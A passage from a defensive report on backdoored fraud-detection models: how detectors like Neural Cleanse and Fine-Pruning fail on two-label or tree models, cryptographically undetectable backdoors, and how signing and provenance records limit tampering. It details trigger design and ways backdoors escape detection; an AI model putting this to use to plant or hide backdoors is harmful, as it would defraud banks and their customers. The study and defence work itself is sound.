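| Reconstruct the trigger from the model's answers | Many queries and a few clean samples | Usually | Perhaps, but the tests used images |
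| Look for odd training records | The training data, and often the trained network | No, because much of the data comes from other banks | Only methods that examine the records alone |
| Prune parts that clean data do not use | An editable model and clean data | Only with an unlocked copy | There is a version for random forests |
| Train a classifier on known good and bad models | Many models of the same kind | No | The results below are for neural networks |

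The vendor has everything in the second column or could produce it. A client that wants these tests will therefore usually have to ask the vendor to run them or to give an outside examiner access. An outside examiner would be the better choice, because an intruder who controlled the vendor's systems might also be able to falsify the vendor's results.

### Reconstructing the trigger

For each label, Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known detectors, searches for the smallest change that would make the model give that label to every input. In a clean model, these changes tend to be similar in size. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one label, so the change for that label should be unusually small.

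Tajalli and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on neural networks that they had backdoored with CatBack, and it detected none of them. For fraud detection, however, that result is almost worthless as evidence. Neural Cleanse normally measures how unusual a label is with the score

$$A=\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},$$

where $s$ is the size of the change for that label and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median. A score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

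A fraud model usually has only two labels, "fraud" and "legitimate", so the detector has only two sizes to compare. The median lies halfway between them, and the MAD equals the distance from the median to either one. The score is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.6745, whether or not the model has a backdoor, and cannot reach 2. Tajalli and colleagues' scores for their four two-label datasets, including the card data, fit this calculation, with all but one between 0.66 and 0.69 for clean and backdoored models alike.

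The same problem arose with Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual correlations among a network's internal signals. The reported natural logarithm of its score is −0.39 for 11 of the 12 models trained on two-label data, which corresponds to a score of 0.6745.

The forest data have seven labels, enough for a real test. Both detectors failed, and the highest Neural Cleanse score on these data, 1.91, belonged to a clean model. A bank whose vendor offers this type of scan should ask how the scan handles a model with two labels.

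DeBackdoor, a method by Popovic and colleagues, needs only the model's outputs. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that move more of the test inputs towards the target label. It occasionally accepts a worse trigger so that the search does not get stuck. It performed almost perfectly on image models, but the tester has to know roughly what type of trigger to look for, such as a patch or a colour filter.

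In a fraud model, the search for a trigger would look for a combination of payment values. A bank could try this on boosted trees, but their scores change in jumps, so a nearly correct combination may lower the score no more than a completely wrong one. A bigger problem is that many combinations should lower a fraud score, such as a small purchase at a shop where the card has been used for years, and the search could report these as triggers.

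### Odd records and unused neurons

Spectral Signatures is a method for finding poisoned records in training data. It takes a neural network's internal representation of each record, finds the direction in which records with the same label differ most, and removes the records that lie furthest out along it. It failed in more than three-quarters of cases, even though Tajalli and colleagues gave it the share of the data they had poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

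General tools for finding unusual records did no better. On US census data, Isolation Forest found none of the 520 poisoned records. DBSCAN found 94 of them but also flagged 14,204 of the 25,528 clean ones. These tools do not depend on the type of model, so a vendor that uses boosted trees would face the same difficulty. Searching the training data would not help if the intruder had altered only the finished model.

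Fine-Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor whether or not anyone has detected it. It switches off neurons that clean data rarely activate, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then trains the network a little more on clean data. On the card data, it cut one network's attack success rate to 0.15 per cent but left another's at 91.49 per cent. Both networks had a clean accuracy of 99.95 per cent afterwards, so a client that checked only accuracy could not have told which one was still dangerous.

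Tajalli and colleagues' published results for Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and Fine-Pruning cover only neural networks. They are not evidence about how to defend XGBoost.

### Pruning trees

The best evidence on tree-based models comes from network security. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) put a backdoor into a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The model classified network connections as attacks or normal traffic. The trigger was a tiny variation in a counter that each internet packet carries. In a normal connection, this counter hardly ever varies.

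To remove the backdoor, the team ran clean connections through the trees and noted which leaves they reached. (A leaf is an endpoint where a tree gives its answer.) They then removed the least-used leaves that labelled traffic harmless. On one dataset, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, while accuracy stayed well above 99 per cent with 90 per cent of the leaves gone. The method still worked with only a hundredth of the clean data.

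On the other dataset, the backdoor still worked about 30 per cent of the time. Bachl and colleagues think this was because some normal connections there also had a varying counter, so clean data reached some of the same leaves. A fraudster's trigger made of common values could survive for the same reason.

A bank with an unlocked model could prune it using its own payments. Removing only leaves that lower the fraud score would mainly risk more false alarms, not more missed fraud. But Bachl and colleagues did not test boosted trees, where removing a leaf could distort scores that depend on several trees together.

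The team also drew partial dependence plots, which show how a model responds to one feature. To make one, the tester sets the feature to the same value in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. In a backdoored neural network, the plot for the counter's variation fell sharply at certain low values for no apparent reason.

That worked because the trigger depended mainly on one feature. Suppose the trigger in the bank example consists of three unrelated values, each found in about one payment in 368, so all three occur together in about one payment in 50 million. If the tester sets one feature to its trigger value, the other two will match in only about one payment in 135,000, so the average score would barely move and the plot would look normal. Plots for pairs of features would be more sensitive, but with 30 features there would be 435 pairs to check.

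### Classifiers trained on known bad models

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the more successful, especially on larger models. Weight analysis calculates statistics from a model's learned numbers and feeds them to a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models.

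The programme measured success with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the three rounds on malware detection, one team's weight analysis scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72.

The first of those rounds is the closest to fraud detection. Its models were small neural networks that classified PDF files using 135 measurements, such as the page count, and the triggers set 3 to 30 of these to chosen values. An AUC of 0.99 suggests that backdoors in networks that process tabular data can leave clear traces in the weights, at least when the examiner has similar models for comparison.

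A bank has no such collection. The vendor could make one by training many clean and backdoored versions of its own model, but the classifier might then recognise only the kinds of backdoor the vendor had thought of. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to their training examples, and that a method developed for one type of data often failed on another.

They also found "natural trojans" in clean models. For example, an image model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and an attacker could exploit that much like a planted trigger. These accidental weaknesses caused false alarms. The distinction may not matter much to a bank at first, since a combination of values that gets fraud approved is worth fixing whoever caused it, but it becomes very important when the bank has to decide whether its vendor has suffered a break-in.

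Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem if backdoors are rare. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that examines only the last layer of a neural network, takes about a millisecond and needs no data. It caught 97.17 per cent of backdoored image models and wrongly flagged 0.95 per cent of clean ones. Suppose a scanner for fraud models did equally well and one update in a thousand had a backdoor. Among a thousand updates, it would probably find the backdoored one and also flag nine or ten clean ones, so an alarm would justify a closer look but not an accusation. This scanner cannot examine boosted trees, because they have no last layer.

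Another recent method could help after an attack has started. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, calculate how much each feature contributes to a neural network's output for each record, group records with similar contributions, and look for a group in which one feature has an unusually strong effect. The method worked on network traffic, which is also tabular data, when 1 per cent of the records contained the trigger.

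In the example bank's traffic, triggered frauds are far rarer than that. But if the bank examined only the frauds its model had missed, 300 out of 3,300, or 9 per cent, would carry the trigger. The bank could add some ordinary payments for comparison, and the share of triggered frauds would still be more than high enough. It would have to wait for the chargebacks, and if it used boosted trees it would need another way to calculate the contributions.

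### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time does not become impractically long as the problem grows. They proved undetectability in two situations, under different assumptions.

One result shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any model from a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Like most modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the attacker's secret key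 can make a valid signature.

Even a tester who could query the original and backdoored models side by side would have no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. But someone who can read the model might notice the added check, because this construction is not designed to hide it.

The other result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and it applies to a particular type of neural network with one hidden layer:

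$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the input, the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random numbers chosen before training, and training sets the weights $w_i$. The attacker trains the model honestly but draws the $g_i$ from a special distribution that looks random. Adding a secret pattern to $x$ then reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the verdict. The team also proved a similar result for another simple network, under a different assumption.

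These proofs rule out a detector that works on every model, but they do not show that a backdoor in a commercial fraud model would be undetectable. The stronger result does not cover boosted trees, and the more general one requires an input large enough to hold a signature.

A card payment has little room for a digital signature. A thief who could choose any amount up to €10,000 to the cent, any second of the day and any of 10 million shops could encode about 60 bits, whereas many common signatures are 512 bits long. The thief also controls the model's features only indirectly. An insurance claim with photographs would have much more room if the model processed the images.

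### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a defender could remove a backdoor without detecting it. In its example, a tax authority buys a fraud model from a dishonest company. The company then sells tax evaders a service that makes small changes to a tax return, such as writing "St." for "Street", so that the model approves it.

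One defense avoids running the model on the suspicious input. If the correct score is close to a linear function of the features, it changes at a nearly steady rate along any straight line. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, gets the model's scores there, and extrapolates to estimate the correct score for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. Each point looks like an ordinary random input, so the backdoor is unlikely to affect many of them.

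The guarantee requires no assumptions about the attacker, but the true answers must lie close to a certain type of function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The main results also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the possible values. Payments are not spread evenly, and vendors use fraud models with hundreds of trees because simple functions do not capture fraud well.

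Another problem is that fraud is rare, so even a model that approves every payment is accurate on average. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the cleaned model will be accurate on average, but a vendor would need a version of the guarantee that applied to frauds alone.

An older defense adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, so that a small trigger loses its effect. The 2022 paper showed that this can work if the defender knows how large the trigger's change to the input can be. The 2024 paper explains that it is otherwise unsafe because an attacker can make the model answer wrongly for all inputs near the chosen one, so the average is wrong too.

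The newest reply, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), identifies a limit on what an attacker can achieve through poisoned labels. A model trained on poisoned data learns to recognise the trigger from examples. A defender who has equally many examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a trigger rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for such a defender to reconstruct.

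Kaneko excludes backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used for training, and an intruder at a fraud vendor might do either. The defender also needs the marked examples. The bank in the example would suffer 3,000 triggered frauds in ten days, but it would not know which of its missed frauds were triggered.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

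Unlike the buyer in most of this research, a client usually has an earlier version of the same model. TrojAI's experience suggests that this would help with detection. When the evaluators made backdoored models by adjusting a single known model, the backdoors became much easier to detect because a detector could examine what had changed.

The bank should compare the old and new versions of the model payment by payment, since averages hide rare changes. It can start by running confirmed frauds through both. Ordinary retraining also makes the new version miss a few frauds that the old one caught, so the staff should ask the vendor what in the new data explains any suspicious group of misses.

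Past frauds are unlikely to contain the trigger, as the 14-year wait shows, so the bank should also make its own test payments. It can take frauds that the old version catches, replace the values that a thief could choose, and score the altered payments with both versions. If scoring a payment takes one millisecond, a bank with the model installed could run 150 million tests in about 42 hours per version on one processor core, or about an hour on 40 cores.

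A client can improve its chances of including the trigger in its tests by trying rare values as often as common ones. In the earlier example of three fields with 100 permitted values each, a random combination has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the trigger. About three million random tests would give a 95 per cent chance of including it.

Many of these artificial payments will score differently in the two versions for harmless reasons. To check whether a suspicious combination is a trigger, the bank can copy it into several hundred other fraudulent payments. A trigger should lower almost all their scores in the new version but not in the old one, whereas an ordinary disagreement between the versions should affect only some of them. A legitimate change, such as greater trust in a particular shop, might also lower many scores, so the vendor would still have to explain the result.

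For boosted trees, the bank could in principle replace random tests with an exact search. Each version's raw output (before the vendor converts it to a score) is a sum of trees, so the difference between them,

$$D(x)=F_{\text{new}}(x)-F_{\text{old}}(x),$$

is also a sum of trees. The bank would look for a possible payment $x$ that makes $D(x)$ strongly negative. According to *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), deciding whether any input can push a sum of trees past a given value is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The same paper notes that models produced by ordinary training may be easier. A search might therefore succeed on a particular pair of versions, but the bank could not count on it.

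If the bank or an outside examiner can open the model file, they can also inspect the trees. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes EKiML, a research tool that can plant a hidden rule in a decision tree or random forest, or look for one by extracting rules from the trees. In a boosted model, the examiner should look first for leaves that sharply lower the score but that few or none of the bank's payments reach. A backdoor spread thinly over hundreds of trees would be harder to find this way.

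If the vendor updates its model by keeping most of the old trees and rebuilding a few branches, as Lin and colleagues' software does, the examiner can concentrate on those branches. If the vendor trains a new model from scratch, nearly every tree will differ, and comparing features will be more useful than comparing trees. The examiner can list features that are new or have gained influence and ask why the model needs them. Removing a feature the model does not need also prevents any trigger from using it.

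The comparison assumes that the old version is clean. If poisoned records put the same backdoor into both versions, they may rate every triggered payment the same way. The bank can reduce this risk by adding a third model that does not share the vendor's data, such as a simple one trained on the bank's own records. That model would catch less fraud overall, but a payment that it rates as highly suspicious and both vendor versions rate as safe would be worth investigating.

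A client of a hosted service cannot run the old version once the vendor has replaced it. The client can ask the vendor to score the same real and test payments with both versions for a few weeks before each change. It should then keep both sets of scores until the chargebacks for that period have arrived.

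## What do model signatures and provenance records prove?

A bank that cannot find a backdoor by testing a model can still check whether anyone has changed it since the vendor signed it. The check is quick and very reliable, but it covers only the last part of the release pipeline. Provenance records, which describe how the vendor made the model and what it used, can extend the proof back towards the training data.

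Models need a slightly different signing method from ordinary programs, because one model can consist of several files, some very large. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one OMS signature can cover a model's weights, configuration files and datasets together. For a fraud vendor, the signed bundle would include the decision trees, the code that computes the features, and the settings.

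### Signing and checking a release

The signing program computes the hash, or fingerprint, of every file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file. The program lists the file names and hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the vendor's private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In symbols, the manifest $M$ and signature $\sigma$ are

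$$M=\{(n_1,H(c_1)),\dots,(n_k,H(c_k))\},\qquad \sigma=\text{Sign}_{sk}(M),$$

where $n_i$ is the name of file $i$, $c_i$ is its contents, $H$ is the hash function and $sk$ is the private key. The client receives files with contents $c_i'$. It accepts the release only if $\sigma$ is the vendor's valid signature on $M$ and $H(c_i')=H(c_i)$ for every file.

A toy release has three files, each containing a single digit and nothing else. Someone changes the digit in the model file from 1 to 0 while the release is in transit to the bank. The table shows the first eight of each hash's 64 characters.

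| File | Signed contents | Hash in the manifest | Received contents | Hash the bank computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 6b86b273 | 0 | 5feceb66 |
| Feature code | 2 | d4735e3a | 2 | d4735e3a |
| Settings | 3 | 4e074085 | 3 | 4e074085 |

Changing one byte of a model file completely changes its hash, so the check fails. The bank then knows which file changed, but not who changed it or what the change does.

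An intruder who replaced the hash in the manifest would invalidate the vendor's signature. Signing a new manifest with another key would produce a valid signature by the wrong signer, so the bank has to check who signed. Deleting the signature would work only if the bank's software accepts unsigned models. Making a harmful model with the same hash as the original would take about $2^{256}$, or $10^{77}$, attempts, far more than any computer could make.

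An extra file is easier to overlook, because all the files listed in the manifest would still match. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that sites hosting models could reject files that the manifest doesn't list. A bank's software could do the same.

The signature also has to cover everything that affects the score. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses unsigned templates and metadata, so it succeeds when defenders sign only some files, such as the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack. A fraud vendor that signed only its decision trees would similarly leave its feature code unprotected.

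### The public log

A vendor can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that ties each signature to an online identity. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signer then adds the signature, the certificate and the model's hash to a public log, which accepts new entries but is designed so that nobody can secretly change old ones.

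The client checks that Sigstore issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected signer, and that the signature matches the files. It also checks that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid, since these short-lived certificates have normally expired by the time of verification.

Sigstore's log could expose an intruder who sent an altered model to one bank and the genuine one to the others. If the intruder signed the altered model through Sigstore, the log would contain a release the vendor had never planned. But Sigstore's *Threat Model* stresses that such detection relies on monitoring. The vendor would have to compare the log with its own list of releases, preferably on a system the intruder could not reach.

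A log entry contains the model's hash, not the model itself, so it would not reveal trade secrets, although competitors could see when the vendor released an update. A vendor that objected to this could run a private copy of Sigstore or use its own keys, both of which OMS allows. Its clients would then lose the independent record, unless someone outside the vendor kept a copy of the private log.

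### Why a backdoored model can have a valid signature

A valid signature proves that a particular signer signed exactly these bytes and that nobody has changed them since. Sigstore warns that a signature does not prove that the person who logged in was entitled to use the account or should have signed the file, or that the file is "good". CoSAI similarly says that a signature does not prove a model's performance or robustness, which depend on its training.

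If an intruder alters the model before the vendor signs it, the altered model carries the vendor's genuine signature, as happened at SolarWinds and LiteLLM. The manifest lists the altered files' hashes, so the client's check succeeds.

A signature check can't detect changes made before the vendor signed the model. The chip maker NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in NGC, its online catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, so a change made during training or storage would pass the check. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication.

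A fraud-detection vendor's training system could sign the finished model, and its packaging system could check that signature before accepting the file. The vendor would then sign the complete release. An intruder in the model store could no longer swap the file unnoticed, but a model trained on poisoned data would still receive both signatures.

An intruder who steals the vendor's private key can sign an altered model on any computer, and the client's check will succeed. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the risk from stolen keys, but someone who takes over the vendor's account can get a new certificate, so Sigstore recommends two-factor login for every account that signs. A vendor with a long-lived key can keep it in a hardware device that signs without releasing the key. This prevents an intruder from copying the key, but not from sending the device an altered model to sign.

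An attacker can also misuse a genuine signature. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that someone who controls the storage can substitute an older model whose signature is still valid. An old fraud model would miss recent kinds of fraud even without a backdoor. The attacker could also bring back a backdoored version that the vendor signed and later withdrew. To prevent this, the client has to check the model's name and version as well as the signer, and keep a list of withdrawn versions.

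### Which check would catch which change?

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, sets rules for building software securely. Its working draft *Threats & mitigations* lists the points where someone could tamper with a program and gives a defence for each. The table below does the same for a fraud model.

It assumes that the vendor publishes a hash and signs the model at release, that a separate system the intruder can't reach writes the provenance record, and that an outside examiner does the rebuild. Rebuilding a model means repeating its training and packaging from the recorded inputs. "Attested hardware" means that the processor that scores payments signs a statement identifying the program and model it has loaded.

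| Where the change happens | Hash | Signature | Provenance record | Rebuild | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | No | Only if it lists the data's hash and someone has a clean copy | No | No |
| Training code in the official repository | No | No | No, but it identifies the version used | No | No |
| A library used in training | No | No | Only if it lists the library and someone knows that version is bad | Only with a clean copy of the library | No |
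| Training or packaging machine | No | No | Only if the change affects what the record lists | Yes | No |
| Model store, before signing | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| False release signed with a stolen key | Only if the intruder cannot change the published hash | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Update channel | Only if the client gets the hash by another route | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone compares its statement with the right hash |
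| Client's server, after installation | Yes, if repeated when the model loads | Yes, if repeated when the model loads | Yes, if repeated when the model loads | Only if the examiner checks the installed copy | Yes, with the right hash |
| Vendor's hosted service | No, the client has no file | No, the client has no file | No, the client has no file | No, the client has no file | Yes, if the client gets the statement and the right hash |

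None of these checks reliably catches poisoned training data. A rebuild could give false reassurance, because the examiner would train on the same poisoned records, get the same backdoored model and report a perfect match. Hashes have a separate weakness. Vendors often publish a file's hash on the same site as the file, and an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other.

Attested hardware is most useful to clients of a hosted service, who otherwise have nothing to check. A bank relying on it would have to trust the processor's maker and know which model hash the vendor had approved. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, designed such a system for models that run on graphics processors, but its hardware attestation depends on Intel technology that was not yet available. Boosted trees can run on ordinary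 processors, for which Intel already offers attested virtual machines, so a vendor of tree models might not have to wait.

### How provenance records extend the proof

CoSAI describes several kinds of claim that a model's producer can sign. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give the model's score on a test. A fraud vendor could use a property claim to report the results of its own backdoor tests. The signature would prove who reported the results, but not that the tests were sound.

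The GitHub user ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that OMS signatures, SLSA provenance records and bills of materials can all be written as in-toto statements, a standard format for records about software. Each statement identifies a file by its hash and records a claim about it.

For example, a fraud vendor's record might show that the vendor's usual build service trained the model whose hash begins 6b86b273, using version 214 of the training code and a particular dataset. The client checks this against the code, service and settings it expects, which the vendor has to tell it in advance. If an intruder trained the model on another machine, the record would list the wrong service or be missing. If the intruder swapped the file after training, its hash would not match the record.

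A provenance record is only as trustworthy as the system that writes it, and SLSA grades those systems. In SLSA's Build track, level 0 means there is no record. At level 1 a record exists, but it is easy to forge. At level 2 a hosted build platform writes and signs the record, so a client can detect changes made after the build. At level 3 the platform also isolates each job from the others and keeps the signing key away from the steps that developers control.

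SLSA Level 3 would make it much harder to change a model during the build, even with a stolen developer login. It would not help if the official build process produced something malicious, as happened at Ultralytics. According to SLSA, its rules also do not currently stop two trusted employees who agree to write and approve a harmful change.

SLSA's working draft proposes a stricter level 4, which would require the record to list everything that went into the build. Without that rule, a record could list the training code but omit the dataset. The draft also proposes keeping the signing key inaccessible to any process that has run a library's code. A similar rule for publishing credentials would have helped LiteLLM in March 2026.

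### Records of the training data

Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that publishers could use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove facts about the datasets behind them. Sharif sets out a method for the data. The vendor hashes every training record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. The vendor signs the root and the number of records.

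The vendor can later prove that a record was in the dataset without revealing the rest. It supplies one hash for each level of the tree, and the client uses them to recompute the root. For a pool of 200 billion transactions, the size that FICO reports, the tree has

$$\lceil \log_2(2\times 10^{11})\rceil = 38$$

levels, so each proof needs 38 hashes of 32 bytes, or about 1.2 kilobytes.

A bank could use such proofs to check that the vendor had trained on the records and fraud labels the bank had sent. If an intruder had changed some of those labels, the altered records would have different hashes and their proofs would fail. The bank could not detect changes to other banks' records, or records that the intruder had added. However, if every bank checked its own records, the banks could add up their totals and compare the sum with the signed number. If the signed number were larger, some records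 would have come from somewhere else.

This would require competing banks to cooperate and a vendor to sign the records as it received them. Vendors normally discard some records and convert others into features before training, so the vendor would also need a provenance record for that step. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) still called Sharif's proposal an individual draft in October 2026, so the internet standards body IETF had not adopted it.

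A bill of materials for a model lists the components used to build it, such as datasets, software libraries and other models. CycloneDX and SPDX are two common formats. The list is most useful after an incident. For example, when PyTorch was compromised in December 2022, a vendor with complete bills of materials could have quickly identified every model it had trained with the affected version.

Sharif points out that these formats describe a model's history but do not verify it cryptographically. The vendor can sign the list so that nobody can change it unnoticed later, but the list contains only what the vendor knew. An intruder's poisoned records would appear in it as part of an ordinary dataset.

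### Can an examiner repeat the training?

If an examiner could retrain the model from the recorded code and data and get the same hash, nobody would have to trust the vendor's training machine. Ordinary software has come close to this. According to Liu and Tsai, when the developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, rebuilt its packages under different conditions, more than 96 per cent came out identical.

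Training is harder to repeat because of random numbers, the varying order of arithmetic and, as Spoczynski and Melara note, optimisations for particular hardware. An examiner can reuse the random numbers if the vendor recorded the seed, the starting value used to generate them. The order of arithmetic is a harder problem because computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6.

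A large neural network learns in many small steps, each of which starts from the weights the previous step produced. A tiny rounding difference early in two otherwise identical training runs can therefore spread to every weight. The resulting models may be equally accurate, but their hashes will not match.

Boosted trees should be easier to reproduce, because the training program chooses each yes-or-no test from a limited list of cut-offs. If a cut-off of €150 reduces the model's error by 12.4 units and one of €160 reduces it by 11.9, a rounding difference in the tenth decimal place will not change the choice. But it might if the two cut-offs are almost equally good, and then all the later trees could differ too.

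The numbers at the ends of the branches could also differ in their last digits, which would change the hash. An examiner can often avoid these problems by using the same software version, seed, type of processor and number of parallel threads as the vendor. Retraining need not take long. Lin and colleagues trained boosted trees on 5.5 million records in about three minutes, although a large vendor would have far more data.

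A client could not do this itself, because the training data include records of other banks' customers. The client would need an outside examiner with access to the vendor's data, or a second team at the vendor with its own machines and logins, an arrangement similar to SolarWinds' separate build environments.

### Models converted after signing

Liu and Tsai studied a simpler kind of repetition. People who run language models on their own computers usually download a compressed version, which stores the weights less precisely to save space. The company that trained the model may have signed the original, but a different publisher often made the compressed file. A signature on that file would prove who published it, but not that it was made from the original, because a dishonest publisher could also sign a backdoored file.

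One study examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of converted model files on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion exactly. The main omission was the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), for which the file format has no field. The weights and other source material were available for 148 of the collections.

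The missing records were a bigger obstacle than the conversion itself. For four collections that published their other inputs, the team could not reproduce the most popular file type from the published information alone. After adding a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, it exactly reproduced seven of the eight files it tried, using an ordinary PC processor.

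Fraud vendors may also convert a trained model to a faster format, but they have an advantage because the same company usually trains and converts the model. The vendor can record the hashes before and after the conversion, along with the tool and its settings, and repeat the conversion on a separate machine. This would reveal tampering during the conversion, but not before it.

Liu and Tsai also tested whether statistics could separate tampering from harmless rounding differences between a rebuilt model and the original. Small random changes in up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could go unnoticed, and a carefully targeted change escaped detection altogether. An examiner who retrained a fraud model and found slight differences would therefore have to explain them before ruling out a backdoor.

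### Who signs models, and who checks?

The tools for signing models are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version in April 2025 and advised developers to sign models during training and check the signatures every time they use the models, though in practice signing has advanced faster than checking.

NVIDIA says it has signed every model of its own in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, but in its guide to secure development it says only that it has "started signing" and that complete coverage is an eventual goal. IBM signs some of its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental in *Signature verification*.

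OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, prototyped automatic signing. The prototype signed each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and recorded the signature in Sigstore's log. Users did not have to learn anything new, which should help adoption. But a signature made at upload proves only who uploaded the model, so it would not reveal earlier tampering on the uploader's computer.

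NVIDIA's software for running models automatically checks downloaded files against stored checksums, but users have to check the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to find the exact model version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run a command.

Kliukovkin found the same pattern in July 2026 in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on company servers, and concluded that checking signatures at that stage "remains manual". In a common setup, KServe downloads the model after the server's security tools have approved the program that will run it. Those tools never examine the model file, so the server would run whatever the storage site sent.

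Kliukovkin proposed that KServe check each model as it downloads and refuse to start if the check fails or the signature is missing. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when he published the study. If KServe refuses to start, a bank should keep the previous version of its fraud model in service, so that an attacker could not switch off fraud detection by deleting a signature.

Speed is a concern for large models. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights takes up to 26 seconds. They want systems to check models before every use because an insider could alter them in storage, and they cite an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In Kliukovkin's test on a 140-gigabyte file, hashing after the download added 53 per cent to delivery time, but hashing during the download added less than 0.1 per cent.

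Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. Fraud models are usually much smaller. At the same rate, hashing a 10-megabyte tree model would take a few hundredths of a second, so a bank could check the model every time the scoring program started.

Maruseac and colleagues thank organisations including Google, HiddenLayer, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft for their work on OMS, and none of these specialises in fraud detection. A fraud vendor might still use ordinary software tools to sign the container or installer that holds its models. To judge how much such a signature proves, a bank should ask which files it covers and when in the release pipeline the vendor applies it.

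## How much damage could it do, and what would limit it?

Sloane thought a trojan model sent out by a fraud-detection company could be catastrophic. No confirmed attack provides a figure to check that against, but two accidents show how far a fault in a shared system can spread and how long recovery takes. In August 2025, PayPal's fraud filter failed and German banks blocked PayPal payments. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

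### PayPal's weekend without a filter

PayPal often collects payment for online purchases by direct debit from the customer's bank account, and it normally screens these debits before sending them to the banks. KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), which describes the incident without naming PayPal, reports that the screening was down from a Friday evening until Monday morning. During that time, more than €10 billion in unchecked debits went to German banks, including single debits of several hundred million euros. KPMG attributes the failure to a technical fault, based on what was known at the time. PayPal blamed an error in a system update, according to Particle.news' *PayPal Glitch Fixed as German Banks Work Through Blocked Debits*.

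The banks were slow to notice. KPMG explains that their systems checked for unusual behaviour by individual customers, and had no effective check for a surge of faulty debits from one large sender. Many banks also ran their checks in batches on weekdays, and few had staff reviewing alerts at the weekend. The banks began blocking PayPal's payments on Monday 25 August, but could not see the full extent of the problem until that evening.

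The €10 billion is the value of the payments, not a loss, and the figure is uncertain. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported it without specifying its sources (Business Recorder, *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*). A banking source gave Reuters a range from hundreds of millions to billions (The Paypers, 2025).
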